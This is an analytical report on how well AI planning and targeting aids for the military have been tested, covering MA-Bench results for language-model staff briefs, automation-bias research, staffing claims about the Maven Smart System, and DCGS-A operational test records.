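| Important | +5 | 536 |
| Slightly important | +2 | 80 |
| Detrimental | −5 | 82 |
| Critically detrimental | −9 | 75 |

The weighted score combines them:

score = (weights of required points made − weights of wrong moves made) ÷ weights of all required points

A perfect brief scores 1. A small rubric might have three required points, weighted 9, 5 and 2, and one possible mistake, weighted 9. A brief that makes the first two points and avoids the mistake scores 14 ÷ 16, or 0.875. A brief that makes all three points but also the mistake scores (16 − 9) ÷ 16, or 0.44. A brief that contains only the mistake scores −0.56.

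The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right and had a weighted score of 0.574. Grok 4.6 scored 0.540, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.514, and the weakest model scored 0.302. With only ten scenarios, each score is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so the order near the top could easily change.

The models did best at repeating what the documents contained. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs met 58 percent of the requirements that a single document answered and 33 percent of those that needed judgement. The models were fairly good at listing what the force must and must not do (72 percent) but poor at identifying what the commander would need to know before deciding (31 percent), arguably the part a commander most wants from a staff.

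### Errors that leave no trace in the text

When a brief failed on a required point, it had usually left the point out altogether. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted nearly 32,000 such failures by keyword and classed 60 percent as omissions, 8 percent as incomplete and under 2 percent as incorrect or unsupported. They could not classify the other 28 percent this way, so the true share of omissions may be well above 60 percent.

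In a scenario about a crisis in Cuba, a table in the packet lists seven governments that have offered help. A brief by Claude Opus 5 cites that table three times but refers to them only as "willing regional partners". The citations would pass a check, but an officer relying on the brief would not know which seven embassies to phone.

Checking for omissions can reduce the time that such software saves. An officer can catch a false statement by checking it against its source, but catching an omission requires knowing what should have been there, which generally means reading the packet. The average MA-Bench packet is about 138,000 characters, or roughly 23,000 words. At 200 words a minute, reading it takes nearly two hours, and the longest packet takes more than three.

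Longer briefs leave out less, and without the 3,000-word limit, models' scores rose by about 0.10 on average. Claude Opus 5 scored the highest, at 0.699. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.08, but it wrote about 7,100 words instead of 2,300, which adds about 24 minutes of reading for each recipient. Giving models more time to reason made no consistent difference.

The briefs also contained an average of three to five wrong moves, depending on the model, of which about two were critical. A brief with four wrong moves, two of them critical, loses only about 0.04 from its weighted score because a typical scenario has around 720 points of required material, so the score mainly reflects coverage. The number of wrong moves should be considered separately, because in a real headquarters one unconfirmed report treated as fact could matter more than a dozen omissions. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest wrong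 moves, at 3.1 per brief, but ranked fifth on the weighted score.

The count of three to five wrong moves per brief is also the least certain number in the study. A language model, GPT-5.6, graded every brief from the rubric without seeing the packets. To check its grading, four planners with formal military education graded a sample of 190 items. They agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the model agreed with them about as well. But on the 42 wrong-move items where the planners reached a majority, they appear to have found the mistake 7 times and the model 19 times. Confusing wording explains some of this gap, and the researchers corrected thirteen items before the main grading, but the count may still be too high.

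One model, Claude Fable 5.1, failed in a different way. Its provider's content filter cut off nine of its fifty briefs mid-sentence, including all the briefs for one crisis. The researchers graded the cut-off briefs as delivered, on the reasonable view that planners cannot use a system that stops working in a crisis.

### No human briefs to compare with

MA-Bench neither confirms nor refutes the 36 percent claim. The planners in the study graded briefs but wrote none, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one. So nobody knows whether a human staff would score above or below 62 percent on the same rubric. Experts built the rubric by listing everything a competent staff should determine, and a real staff short of time might miss half of it.

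The benchmark also measures models working alone, with all the documents in one prompt, so it does not test the claim. It includes no score for Thunderforge or for people using any such tool. A multi-step planning system might do considerably better than a plain model. Scale AI sells such systems, so a benchmark on which plain models fall short does not hurt its business, though deliberate distortion would be easy to expose because the data is openly released.

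MA-Bench makes the claim of "equal or higher" quality harder to accept without evidence. If drafts leave out a third or more of the required points, that claim depends on people noticing what is missing, or on control groups that missed just as much. Scale AI could easily settle the matter by having the unnamed organisation's judges score both sets of briefs against a similar rubric and publishing the results.

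### Fourteen students against two

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) compared an AI-written brief with a human one. Weist, a retired officer, teaches at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, where Kepley was a student. Fourteen students did mission analysis the traditional way, with little AI support, while two others built AI agents on Palantir's Vantage platform. One agent worked through the orders and doctrine, another handled intelligence, a third combined the results, and a fourth turned them into slides.

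The 14 students took about five hours, although the times listed for analysis, slides and rehearsal add up to five and a half. The pair took two hours, including one hour to set up the agents. If everyone worked throughout, the students used 70 hours of labour and the pair used 4, a saving of 94 percent. A vendor could advertise this number even though the two teams did not produce the same thing.

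The AI brief reached what the article calls 60 percent equivalence to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. If the score is a simple average over slides, those slides made up at least a third of the brief. They matter because the brief has to show a commander the terrain and where the enemy is. The brief also lacked items such as risk assessments, which Weist and Kepley blame on gaps in their instructions to the agents. The agents ran on models of the GPT-4.1 class, and newer ones would probably handle graphics better.

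"Equivalence" is an awkward measure of quality because 100 percent means an exact match to the human product. Weist and Kepley considered the AI's problem and mission statements clearer than the students', but on this scale any difference lowers the AI's score, even an improvement. If the students missed something important, the AI got no credit for including it.

The experiment was a single trial with one staff on each side, and the article names no graders. It also changed both the size of the team and the software, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Two capable students without AI might have produced a passable brief in two hours because they had nobody else to coordinate with. The college could easily have added a third team of two students working by hand, which would have made the result much easier to interpret.

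### Cyber-defence plans and 17 human teams

Sarjakivi and Moilanen's *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* used a larger human comparison group, drawn from Locked Shields, a NATO exercise in which national teams defend the networks of a fictional country. The 2025 exercise involved more than 4,000 people, and all 17 defending teams received the same scenario and order. The researchers gave this material to five AI agents of increasing complexity, each run on three language models.

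Three experts who had led national teams in the exercise scored the resulting plans. The best plan got 7 out of 10 for overall quality and 80 percent for feasibility. One agent, running on GPT-5, got full marks for choosing which systems to defend first. All the others invented systems or left some out. The most elaborate agent used a wargaming tool to improve another agent's plan, but it focused on partly invented technical details and lost the complete list of systems.

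The agents were much weaker at judging team size, proposing teams that were on average 85 percent smaller than the real ones. The researchers suggest that the models had learned from older exercises, when teams were far smaller. Smaller teams are not always worse, but the high-performing human teams were only 23 percent below the average size.

The human plans were not available, so Sarjakivi and Moilanen reconstructed the teams' main choices from reports written after the exercise. The experts never scored a human plan, so there is no human score to compare with the 7 out of 10, much like the 62 percent in MA-Bench. Each AI plan was also the most complete and coherent of three attempts, which overstates the agents' performance unless a human makes the same selection in practice. Sarjakivi and Moilanen conclude that AI can "significantly accelerate" planning but report no timings for people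 or machines. Their results support a narrower claim, that a language model given carefully chosen background material can draft a cyber-defence plan that experienced leaders consider decent, though they would still need to correct its staffing.

### Do people decide better with an aid?

Of these tests, only the one by the unnamed organisation seems to have compared similar teams with and without an aid. Psychologists have run controlled experiments of that kind since the 1990s, and their results give some idea of what to expect.

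In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Half the students had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed attention, and they knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. These students still showed both forms of automation bias. They missed about 41 percent of the events the aid failed to flag, while students without it missed about 3 percent of the same events. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about 65 percent of the time.

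In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a more military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off with greater knowledge. A short introductory course for officers might therefore make over-reliance worse before further training makes it better. But the participants were members of the public, and trained crews may behave differently.

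The broadest historical evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, also from 2024, in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with an AI aid did better than people without one, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Combinations tended to fall short of the better of the two on tasks that involved making a decision, and did relatively better on creating content. Writing a mission analysis brief is closer to creating content and choosing a COA is closer to making a decision, so the 36 percent claim concerns one of the more promising uses. The experiments were mostly civilian and used models much weaker than today's.

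Recent military experiments add only limited evidence. In a 2026 study by Jei and colleagues, commanders, most of them cadets, performed better with an aid, but that aid flagged changes on a screen and wrote no text. At DASH-2, the 711th Human Performance Wing, a US Air Force research unit, collected data on operators' performance and workload. Air University reports the general finding that AI can speed up decisions while people stay at the centre of the process. Separate results for problems where the software was right and problems where it was wrong would be much more informative, because an overall average can hide automation bias when the software is usually right.

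The staff college experiment did not measure the bias either. Weist and Kepley acknowledge that staffs may accept polished text uncritically, but argue that human validation and training reduce the risk. That is plausible, but students in the 1999 study had training and perfectly reliable gauges, and many still followed the machine. Scale AI's July paper is more cautious on this point than the company's advertising. It warns that such systems can "subtly steer judgement" by directing attention, even when no individual answer is wrong.

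Some of the possible harm would also take years to appear. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders develop intuition through practice, and that deferring to software gradually erodes it. They did not test this experimentally, and an afternoon's trial could not. An army could test it by training some officers with such tools and others without them, then comparing their unaided work years later.

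### How many omissions a staff has to catch

MA-Bench's results make it possible to estimate how much automation bias a planning staff could tolerate. On average, the models' drafts contained 57 percent of the critically important points. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a staff working without AI finds 80 percent of them. Suppose also that a staff using a draft keeps everything correct in it and finds some share of the points it left out. The final brief then contains

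0.57 + 0.43 × (share of omissions caught)

of the important points. If the staff catches 80 percent of the omissions, as it would if it read the packet just as carefully as before, the brief covers 91 percent and is clearly better than unaided work. If the draft looks so complete that the staff catches only 40 percent, the brief covers 74 percent and is worse. The break-even point is about 53 percent. A better model lowers it: with a draft that contained 70 percent of the points, catching a third of the omissions would be enough.

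The estimate assumes that the points a model misses are no harder for people to find than the others. MA-Bench suggests that models mostly miss points that call for judgement. People may also have more trouble finding these, which would make the break-even point harder to reach.

A headquarters can protect its catch rate by having one or two officers read the whole packet and write down the main points before they see the draft. For an average MA-Bench packet, each officer would need about two hours to read and perhaps another two to write. Those hours would cancel the time saved in an exercise like the staff college's, where the whole job took five hours, but they would matter little where a planning team otherwise needs a week.

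## Maven Smart System in exercises: 20 people for the work of 2,000

A targeting cell does narrower work than a planning staff. It takes reports of possible targets, decides which ones the force may and should attack, and finds a weapon for each. The best-known claim about the Maven Smart System is that it let a cell of about 20 people at the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps match the work of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

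### From detection to damage assessment

Maven helps at every step of an attack, and only some of that help comes from AI. Computer-vision models scan satellite images and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. The system places the detection on a map beside radar tracks, intercepted signals and other reports. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide by the think tank CSIS.

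An algorithm then ranks the aircraft and launchers that could attack the target, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The software sends the strike request up the chain of command for approval, then to the firing unit. Afterwards, analysts examine the damage on the same screen. Newer versions also let users ask a language model questions in plain English.

### Scarlet Dragon

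The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Marine Col. Drew Cukor, who ran it, wanted the results to go straight to the people who order strikes, and Palantir built the map-based platform for this. In 2020 the XVIII Airborne Corps, which keeps troops ready to deploy at short notice, began testing it in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The exercises started as a bottom-up effort by soldiers, according to DefenseScoop's *XVIII Airborne Corps, other units test their data prowess at Scarlet Dragon* (2023).

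In the early tests, software found a single tank on the corps's home base in satellite images, soldiers confirmed it, and the system alerted a rocket launcher. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes the tank as decommissioned, while Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes it as inflatable. Later exercises were far more demanding. By early 2023 they included Apache helicopters, B-52 bombers and NATO allies, according to the U.S. Army's *Data-centric exercise showcases joint capabilities, lethality*.

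The corps improved the software in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise. At least 21 companies took part, and their engineers worked beside the soldiers, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The study calls the exercises operational tests within the development process. They were good for finding faults quickly but lacked the independence that US law requires of an operational test, because the corps was testing a system it was helping to build.

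The size of the reported gain depends on the comparator. In the first exercise of the series, passing a target digitally from the software to the launcher took 743 minutes. By August 2024 it took less than one minute, Brig. Gen. John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, told a conference. That is more than 700 times as fast as the prototype's first attempt, which was much slower than what US forces could already do. In 2003, an officer in the Iraq war's targeting cell said that the cell had provided urgent support to special forces "within two to three minutes".

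### How the claim spread

Probasco's study, published in August 2024, appears to be the earliest public source for the comparison. It credits the corps with "an ability to match the performance" of the 2003 cell, which it says is widely viewed as the most efficient in US military history. Probasco does not footnote the sentence, define "performance", identify the exercise or give the number of targets for either the corps or the cell.

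The study came out of an agreement between CSET, the corps and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, and the corps supplied data from the system. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that the laboratory had worked with Cukor in 2018 on a platform for the project. The researchers interviewed many participants and watched one development exercise, in June 2023. They were studying how the corps had built the software, and they considered details of its use too sensitive to publish. The corps may well have had good data behind the comparison, but readers can only treat it as a sponsor's figure that a think tank passed on.

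Later versions of the claim were stronger. Army Times wrote within weeks that 20 soldiers had "managed the same workload". In May 2025 Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, whose National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency ran part of Maven, said the corps had used it to "match and even exceed" the 2003 performance, according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025). A 2026 CSET report says 20 people accomplished what "had required a team of 2,000", and cites only CSET's own 2024 study. None of these adds data. CSIS quotes Probasco's passage in full and calls it the most striking public measure of the system's productivity gains.

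### A cell of 25 in a building of 1,966

Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force account written during the 2003 war, gives a very different size for the cell. It describes a "25-person team" at an air base on the Arabian Peninsula that handled targets not in the day's plan.

The cell sat inside the Combined Air Operations Center, the headquarters for the whole air campaign. That headquarters had 1,966 people on 21 March 2003, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an official tally of the war's first month. They ran a campaign of more than 41,000 sorties, including refuelling, airlift and leaflet drops. The "2,000" most likely comes from counting the headquarters instead of the cell. Probasco writes that the cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, which fits this explanation.

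The corps's cell had 20 people and the other cell had 25, a saving of 20 percent. If the 25 were only one of three shifts, the full cell had 75 people and the saving is 73 percent. The corps's cell also benefited from the work of people outside it, including satellite operators and the engineers at those companies, and nobody has published a count of them.

The claim could still contain a good deal of truth. The 25 must have relied on others in the building to interpret images, find aircraft and check locations, and the corps's 20 may have done some of that work with the software. The true saving would then lie between 20 and 99 percent, which is too wide a range for an army to use in deciding how many people to put in a headquarters.

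### What the corps could have matched

The 2003 cell's throughput, the obvious measure for comparison, was low. In 720 hours, coalition forces flew 156 missions against time-sensitive targets, a category limited to leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and another 686 against other targets that moved or emerged during the day. That is about 1.2 missions an hour. The cell could probably have handled more. Its rate also depended on how many such targets the coalition found and how many aircraft were free, whereas the organisers of an exercise decide how many targets appear.

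If "performance" meant the time from detection to firing, the conditions matter even more. Stutz (2003) reports in *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* that the Iraq team had to estimate the danger to civilians before every strike and look for a weapon that would reduce it. Scarlet Dragon cells also practise filtering out unlawful targets, but it is easier for them to be quick because they fire at practice targets, where a wrong estimate harms no one.

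The 2003 cell's reputation for efficiency is also little evidence of what its strikes achieved. Human Rights Watch's *Hundreds of Civilian Deaths in Iraq Were Preventable* (2003) found that 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders killed dozens of civilians but none of the intended targets. The Air Force tally also lists 50 time-sensitive missions against leaders, probably much the same strikes. A modern cell could match the 2003 cell's minutes per target and still hit none of the people it was targeting.

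### Shared data or AI

Twenty years of progress in ordinary computing separate the two cells. The 2003 cell had networked software, and Orban watched an officer call up satellite photos, available aircraft and weapons stocks with a few clicks. But the air campaign's communications links had a combined capacity of 783 megabits per second, less than a single fast home connection today.

Much of Maven's benefit seems to come from putting data in one place. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Cukor said that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If he was right, software that gathered the data instantly would let an analyst examine 33 times as much material, without any AI. Cukor was probably not quoting a measurement, and he has reason to make the old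 way sound bad, but even if analysts spent much less of their time gathering data than he said, shared data alone could still bring a large gain.

The corps could separate the effect of Maven's AI from that of its connected databases by giving three teams of 20 the same recorded day of reports. The first team would use software like that of 2003, the second would use Maven with its AI switched off, and the third would use the full system. The second team would be easy to arrange because soldiers can already disable the algorithms. If it did nearly as well as the third, an army could get most of the benefit by connecting its databases.

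Another staffing claim has the same problem, and outsiders cannot check it at all. According to Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*, which relays a report in The Economist, a classified study found that Maven let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower. The source is retired Col. Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on the system and mentioned the study on a podcast. This tenfold saving is smaller than the hundredfold saving claimed for striking fleeting targets, but the two claims do not conflict because planning a war is a different job.

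### Forty-five seconds a target

In a 2024 Bloomberg Businessweek article, Manson reported a targeting officer's estimate that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the time for each target from two minutes to 45 seconds. The estimate is one user's impression, not the result of a timed trial, but it usefully compares the same person doing the same task.

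A person can confirm in 45 seconds that an image shows a tank, but can't also work out who lives nearby in that time. The estimate therefore makes sense only if other people do that work before or after the approval. By the officer's own figures, 20 people without Maven could approve 600 targets an hour. That is about 500 times the rate at which the coalition flew missions against such targets in 2003, so approving a target is evidently a small part of the work of striking it.

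Probasco describes Army leaders' aim as 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. In a May 2025 speech, Whitworth still called this a vision. Newswav's later account of the speech, *‘We want to use it for everything’*, states that Maven is "currently able" to do this, and refers to recommendations instead of decisions. Other figures suggest that the aim is still some way off. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, puts the system's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day (about 208 an hour) with them. According to Kraus, the corps passed along 267 possible targets on its busiest day of helping Ukraine, or about 11 an hour.

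Shared equally among 20 people, 1,000 decisions an hour means 50 decisions each, or 72 seconds per decision. The time shrinks quickly if more than one person has to look at each target:

| Who examines each target | Time per person per target |
|---|---|
| One of the 20 | 72 seconds |
| Three of the 20, such as an analyst, a civilian-harm specialist and an approving officer | 24 seconds |
| One commander, who decides all 1,000 | 3.6 seconds |

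Counting dismissals makes the aim more reasonable. If the cell dismissed 900 candidates at 30 seconds each, it would have seven and a half minutes of one person's time for each of the other 100. That could be sensible if the cell spends the saved time on the hard cases.

Evidence on whether people use the time to check is mixed. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Probasco, however, reports that soldiers deliberately switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling, which is the opposite of automation bias. But soldiers can notice a general decline over many images and still miss a single wrong label when they have 45 seconds to look at it.

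### 60 percent against 84

The only widely reported test of Maven against people compared its accuracy with that of the corps's analysts. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and the analysts 84 percent, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. The account omits how many images each was given, how long the analysts had, and how the testers counted false alarms.

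What the 60 percent means for a cell depends on how it uses the software. Suppose that the figures are recall, the share of real targets found, and that software and analysts miss targets independently. Analysts who examine every image find 84 of 100 tanks. If they also use the software as a second pair of eyes, the two together find

1 − (0.40 × 0.16) ≈ 0.94

or 94 tanks. But if the analysts look only at what the software flags, they confirm 0.60 × 0.84, or 50 tanks, far fewer than they would have found without it.

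The second arrangement makes sense when there are too many images for people to examine. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its pictures. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. If a cell has time to examine only a tenth of its images, its analysts find 8 of the 100 tanks unaided and 50 if the software screens every image first. On these assumptions, screening finds more tanks whenever people could examine less than 60 percent of the images, which is nearly always the case with satellite pictures. False alarms would narrow the advantage, because analysts have to spend time rejecting them.

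Accuracy varies widely with terrain and weather. According to the account of the 60 percent test, the software did worse outside deserts because most of its training data came from them. Newswav, citing US officials, reports that accuracy can fall below 30 percent in deserts such as western Iraq, where weather can abruptly change the landscape. These explanations are hard to reconcile, though both suggest that the software is less accurate when the ground looks different from its training images. Manson gives a clearer example in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The algorithms were poor at finding tanks in Ukraine's snow in 2022, so the Americans gathered new images and had companies retrain the software overnight.

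Maven has very probably improved since the test. Its detections in Somalia, where the project first used it, were wrong more than half the time, and CSIS writes that "by all accounts" performance has risen dramatically since 2024. But no newer overall accuracy rate seems to be public, and the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Manson reports that an effort to put target recognition aboard drones had not succeeded overall, though the algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer.

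### The people who use it

The best evidence for Maven may be how many headquarters want it. It had 20,000 users by May 2025, more than four times as many as 14 months earlier. *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) reports that NATO bought its own version that spring and declared it fully operational in August 2026 after extensive testing. About 550 people used it in exercises at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre. American forces have also used Maven in combat, including in the 2026 Iran war. Orders from above explain some of this growth, but soldiers who are willing to switch off a failing algorithm would probably also complain if the whole platform were useless.

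In November 2026 Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said that automated target recognition in general had "really earned its place in our ecosystem" and taken a huge burden off analysts (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). He also said that suppliers had continually overpromised automated analysis, which "doesn't exist today". If he is right, Maven can take over much of a targeting cell's searching but won't make up for a shortage of analysts.

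## Operational test records of command and intelligence software, from DCGS-A to current AI tools

More than a decade before Maven spread through American headquarters, soldiers were asking for another Palantir product. Intelligence officers in Afghanistan used it to look for patterns in roadside bombings, and many preferred it to the Army's own software, the Distributed Common Ground System–Army (DCGS-A). DCGS-A collects satellite pictures, intercepted signals, informants' reports and other intelligence, and helps analysts work out which reports concern the same person, vehicle or enemy unit, a task they call fusion. The Army had spent more than $2.3 billion on DCGS-A by 2012, according to Defense One's *Distributed common ground system comes under fire* (2012).

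Independent testers examined DCGS-A and its successors repeatedly between 2011 and 2022, which is rare for software of this kind. In 2012 they also surveyed Palantir's users, then withdrew their report on the survey and issued a less favourable one.

### From a laboratory door to concertina wire

The Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Army's independent test agency, tested a new version of DCGS-A in an Arizona laboratory in August and September 2011. *Distributed Common Ground System*, an entry in DOT&E's annual report for 2012, records that operators could carry out all the key missions but had to fuse reports on individuals and organisations by hand. The system had an essential failure every 3.8 hours on average, against a requirement of 160 hours. DOT&E still judged it mature enough to enter production before a full operational test.

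In that test, a brigade used the system in the field at Fort Stewart, Georgia, in May and June 2012. This time DOT&E found it not effective, not suitable and not survivable, the last because it was vulnerable to cyber attack.

The system failed on effectiveness mostly because of its layout. The fusion software ran only in a compartment for the most secret intelligence, while most of the reports it needed were on the less secret side. A single secured door separated the two sides in the laboratory, but in the field they were separated by guarded entrances and concertina wire, so analysts had to walk back and forth and push data through a security gateway. DOT&E concluded that this "severely degraded" their ability to produce one picture of the enemy. Reboots and failures also interrupted operators every eight hours on average, and operators often had to redo lost work.

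The laboratory test missed the layout problem, and a benchmark of the fusion software would have missed it too. DOT&E explains that weak training and immature procedures took up the testers' attention in Arizona, so they never watched a mission from start to finish.

The Army's test command judged the same system's effectiveness more favourably than DOT&E did, calling it "effective with significant limitations", but agreed that it was neither suitable nor survivable. Defenders and critics of the programme could therefore each have quoted an independent tester on effectiveness.

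The Army then removed the most secret compartment, fixed the worst security faults and named the result Release 1. In a memo dated 1 November 2012, DOT&E advised that Release 1 would be at least as good as what soldiers already had. The Washington Times (2012) reported the memo as a failing grade. Both descriptions are fair, because the failing grade applied to the version in the field test, not to Release 1. But matching the current system is a low standard for a new product, and Release 1 did not fully meet the requirement for fusion because the Army had removed the software that performed it. The Pentagon approved full deployment that December.

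### Ten planted stories

DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2016) describes a better-designed test of the next version, Release 2, at Fort Bliss, Texas, in May 2015. A brigade fought a mock war against insurgents and a partly simulated enemy corps. Testers wrote ten story lines, including a bomb factory, a plot to kill a mayor and the movement of an enemy reserve force. They planted clues to each in terabytes of other material, some of it real intelligence from war zones with the names changed. The brigade's analysts had to find the clues and work out what the enemy was doing.

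Soldiers in the test found and destroyed the bomb factory so much sooner than expected that the opposing force set up a second, and then a third. DOT&E judged DCGS-A Release 2 effective, and suitable as long as the Army trained its users intensively. It judged the system not survivable because of weaknesses in the Army networks it connected to.

The testers knew what the enemy was doing, so they could check whether the analysts' conclusions were true. Almost none of the headline comparisons for newer tools include such a check. The mayor's story also shows the limits of an intelligence tool's effect on a mission. The analysts learned that insurgents had kidnapped the mayor and planned to execute him, and they told the commander, who decided that other operations mattered more. This case would count as a success if the measure were plots uncovered, but not if it were assassinations prevented.

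The test data only partly support DOT&E's statement, in its annual report for 2015, that the unit had found and used the clues for all ten stories. The full report attributes that finding to daily meetings of testers and observers. The data confirmed the expected intelligence work for all five insurgent stories but only two of the five conventional ones. In one of the other three, DOT&E found no sign that the brigade had acted against enemy air-defence radars. The commander may have chosen not to, or the proof may have been in the 6,090 files that the Army's testers handed over. Of 113 planned measures of performance, 61 had enough data to evaluate, and the key measures for fusion, targeting and data synchronisation were not among those 61.

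Ten successes out of ten would also be a small sample. At 95 percent confidence, the true success rate could be as low as 74 percent, and all ten came from one well-trained brigade.

The test also had no second brigade working without Release 2 for comparison. The brigade's commander said that the system helped produce useful intelligence in hours instead of days or weeks, but that is one officer's impression. The Army ordered his staff to use the system's tool for coordinating surveillance requests, but they went back to an Excel spreadsheet. Users rated the system's usability "low-marginal", though DOT&E had found DCGS-A effective.

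### What 96 percent of users could show

Palantir's users were far happier. Gen. Raymond Odierno, the Army's chief of staff, ordered an evaluation of the software in February 2012, after the 82nd Airborne Division asked to buy it for southern Afghanistan. The Army's test command interviewed soldiers there and completed a 50-page report dated 25 April. According to *Trump, Palantir, and the Battle to Clean Up a Huge Army Procurement* (Brill, 2017), the report found that 96 percent of the personnel using Palantir called it effective and easy to use. The report recommended installing more Palantir servers.

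A revised report, dated 25 May, dropped that recommendation. The Washington Times (2012), which obtained internal documents, reported that the revision also dropped a proposal for formal training classes on the software, left out a paragraph on how analysts could search several databases at once, and moved a supervisor's complaint that DCGS-A was "overcomplicated" from the recommendations to a list of comments at the back. In June the head of the Army's Operational Test Command formally withdrew the April version, and a memo from Afghanistan ordered every copy destroyed. Brill calls the April version a draft that the Army never issued, but the newspaper reports that the test command had published it internally.

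On 12 May a senior official on the Army's intelligence staff, which sponsored DCGS-A, emailed the test command to object to the recommendation on servers. The next day an officer at the command replied that he was rescinding the report. An Army general investigated and found no undue influence and no intent to deceive, The Washington Times reported that November. Rep. Duncan Hunter, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said this conclusion did not match the evidence in the general's report.

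In written answers to TheBlaze (2014), the Army said that the revision ensured the report reflected the software's strengths and weaknesses and kept its recommendations "in line with the report's purpose". That is a reasonable defence of changing the recommendations, since a survey of users is weak evidence for what an army should buy, but it does less to justify deleting a factual paragraph about database searches. An Army official told colleagues that the first report contained inaccuracies, which might explain the deletion, but the newspaper's account does not identify any. Even if everyone acted in good faith, the sponsor of a rival product pressed an independent tester to change its findings, and the tester did so within weeks.

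The 96 percent figure also has limits, which the dispute over the report tended to hide. It covers only people who were using Palantir. In a hypothetical case, if 100 analysts tried a program, 25 disliked it and stopped using it, and 72 of the remaining 75 approved of it, a survey of current users would find 96 percent approval, although only 72 percent of those who tried the program liked it. Brill does not give the number of people surveyed, the wording of the question or a comparable figure for DCGS-A.

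Users can judge well whether software is easy to use and fairly well whether it saves them time, but they are poor judges of whether it is complete. If the software fails to import a report, an analyst who never sees it has no reason to complain. A survey also cannot establish whether the analysts' conclusions about the enemy were true, whereas the planted stories at Fort Bliss could do so at least in part.

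On balance, the soldiers' accounts still make a good case that Palantir was easier to use and probably faster. They were at war, and many had worked with both Palantir and DCGS-A. Commanders kept asking for Palantir even though headquarters resisted. Brill counts 28 urgent requests over four years, but adds that Palantir's sales staff often encouraged them. Users told GAO that the product was easier to operate and saved them time, according to The Washington Times (2013). DCGS-A also had defenders, including Col. Dave Pendall, a former division intelligence officer in eastern Afghanistan, who told reporters that it had met his requirements (The Washington Times, December 2012).

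Testimonials from officers do not show how much faster a tool makes their work. The 82nd Airborne's chief intelligence officer wrote that hard problems took several days with existing tools and a few hours with Palantir. Three years later, the brigade commander at Fort Bliss praised DCGS-A in almost the same terms. Such testimonials are therefore not much help in choosing between the two products.

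The claim closest to a mission outcome appears in Palantir's (2016) lawsuit against the Army, which stated that use of the company's software "corresponded with a significant improvement" in the rate at which troops found and cleared bombs. This rate is a far better measure than user satisfaction. But the passage includes no rates or unit names, and a unit that received new software in the middle of a bombing campaign may also have received more patrols, dogs and detectors. A reasonable test would have compared similar units before and after only some of them got the software, and the Army presumably had the records to do this.

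The Army's case against Palantir was no better founded. A general said on television that Palantir's product performed 8 to 10 percent of the functions DCGS-A required. Defense News' *Palantir claims Army misled to keep it out of DCGS-A program* (2016) reports that Palantir argued in a court motion that the evaluations behind this figure never happened because the Army cancelled them. An information paper for Congress had described one such evaluation, and the Army conceded in testimony that this was "probably not a good characterization of what actually occurred". Counting functions is a poor method anyway, since a program with a tenth of the functions might cover most of an analyst's daily work.

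Palantir won its lawsuit, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2018. The court held that the Army had broken procurement law by failing to determine whether commercial products could meet its needs (Justia's *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018)), but it did not decide which software was better at finding bombs.

### Palantir's own operational tests

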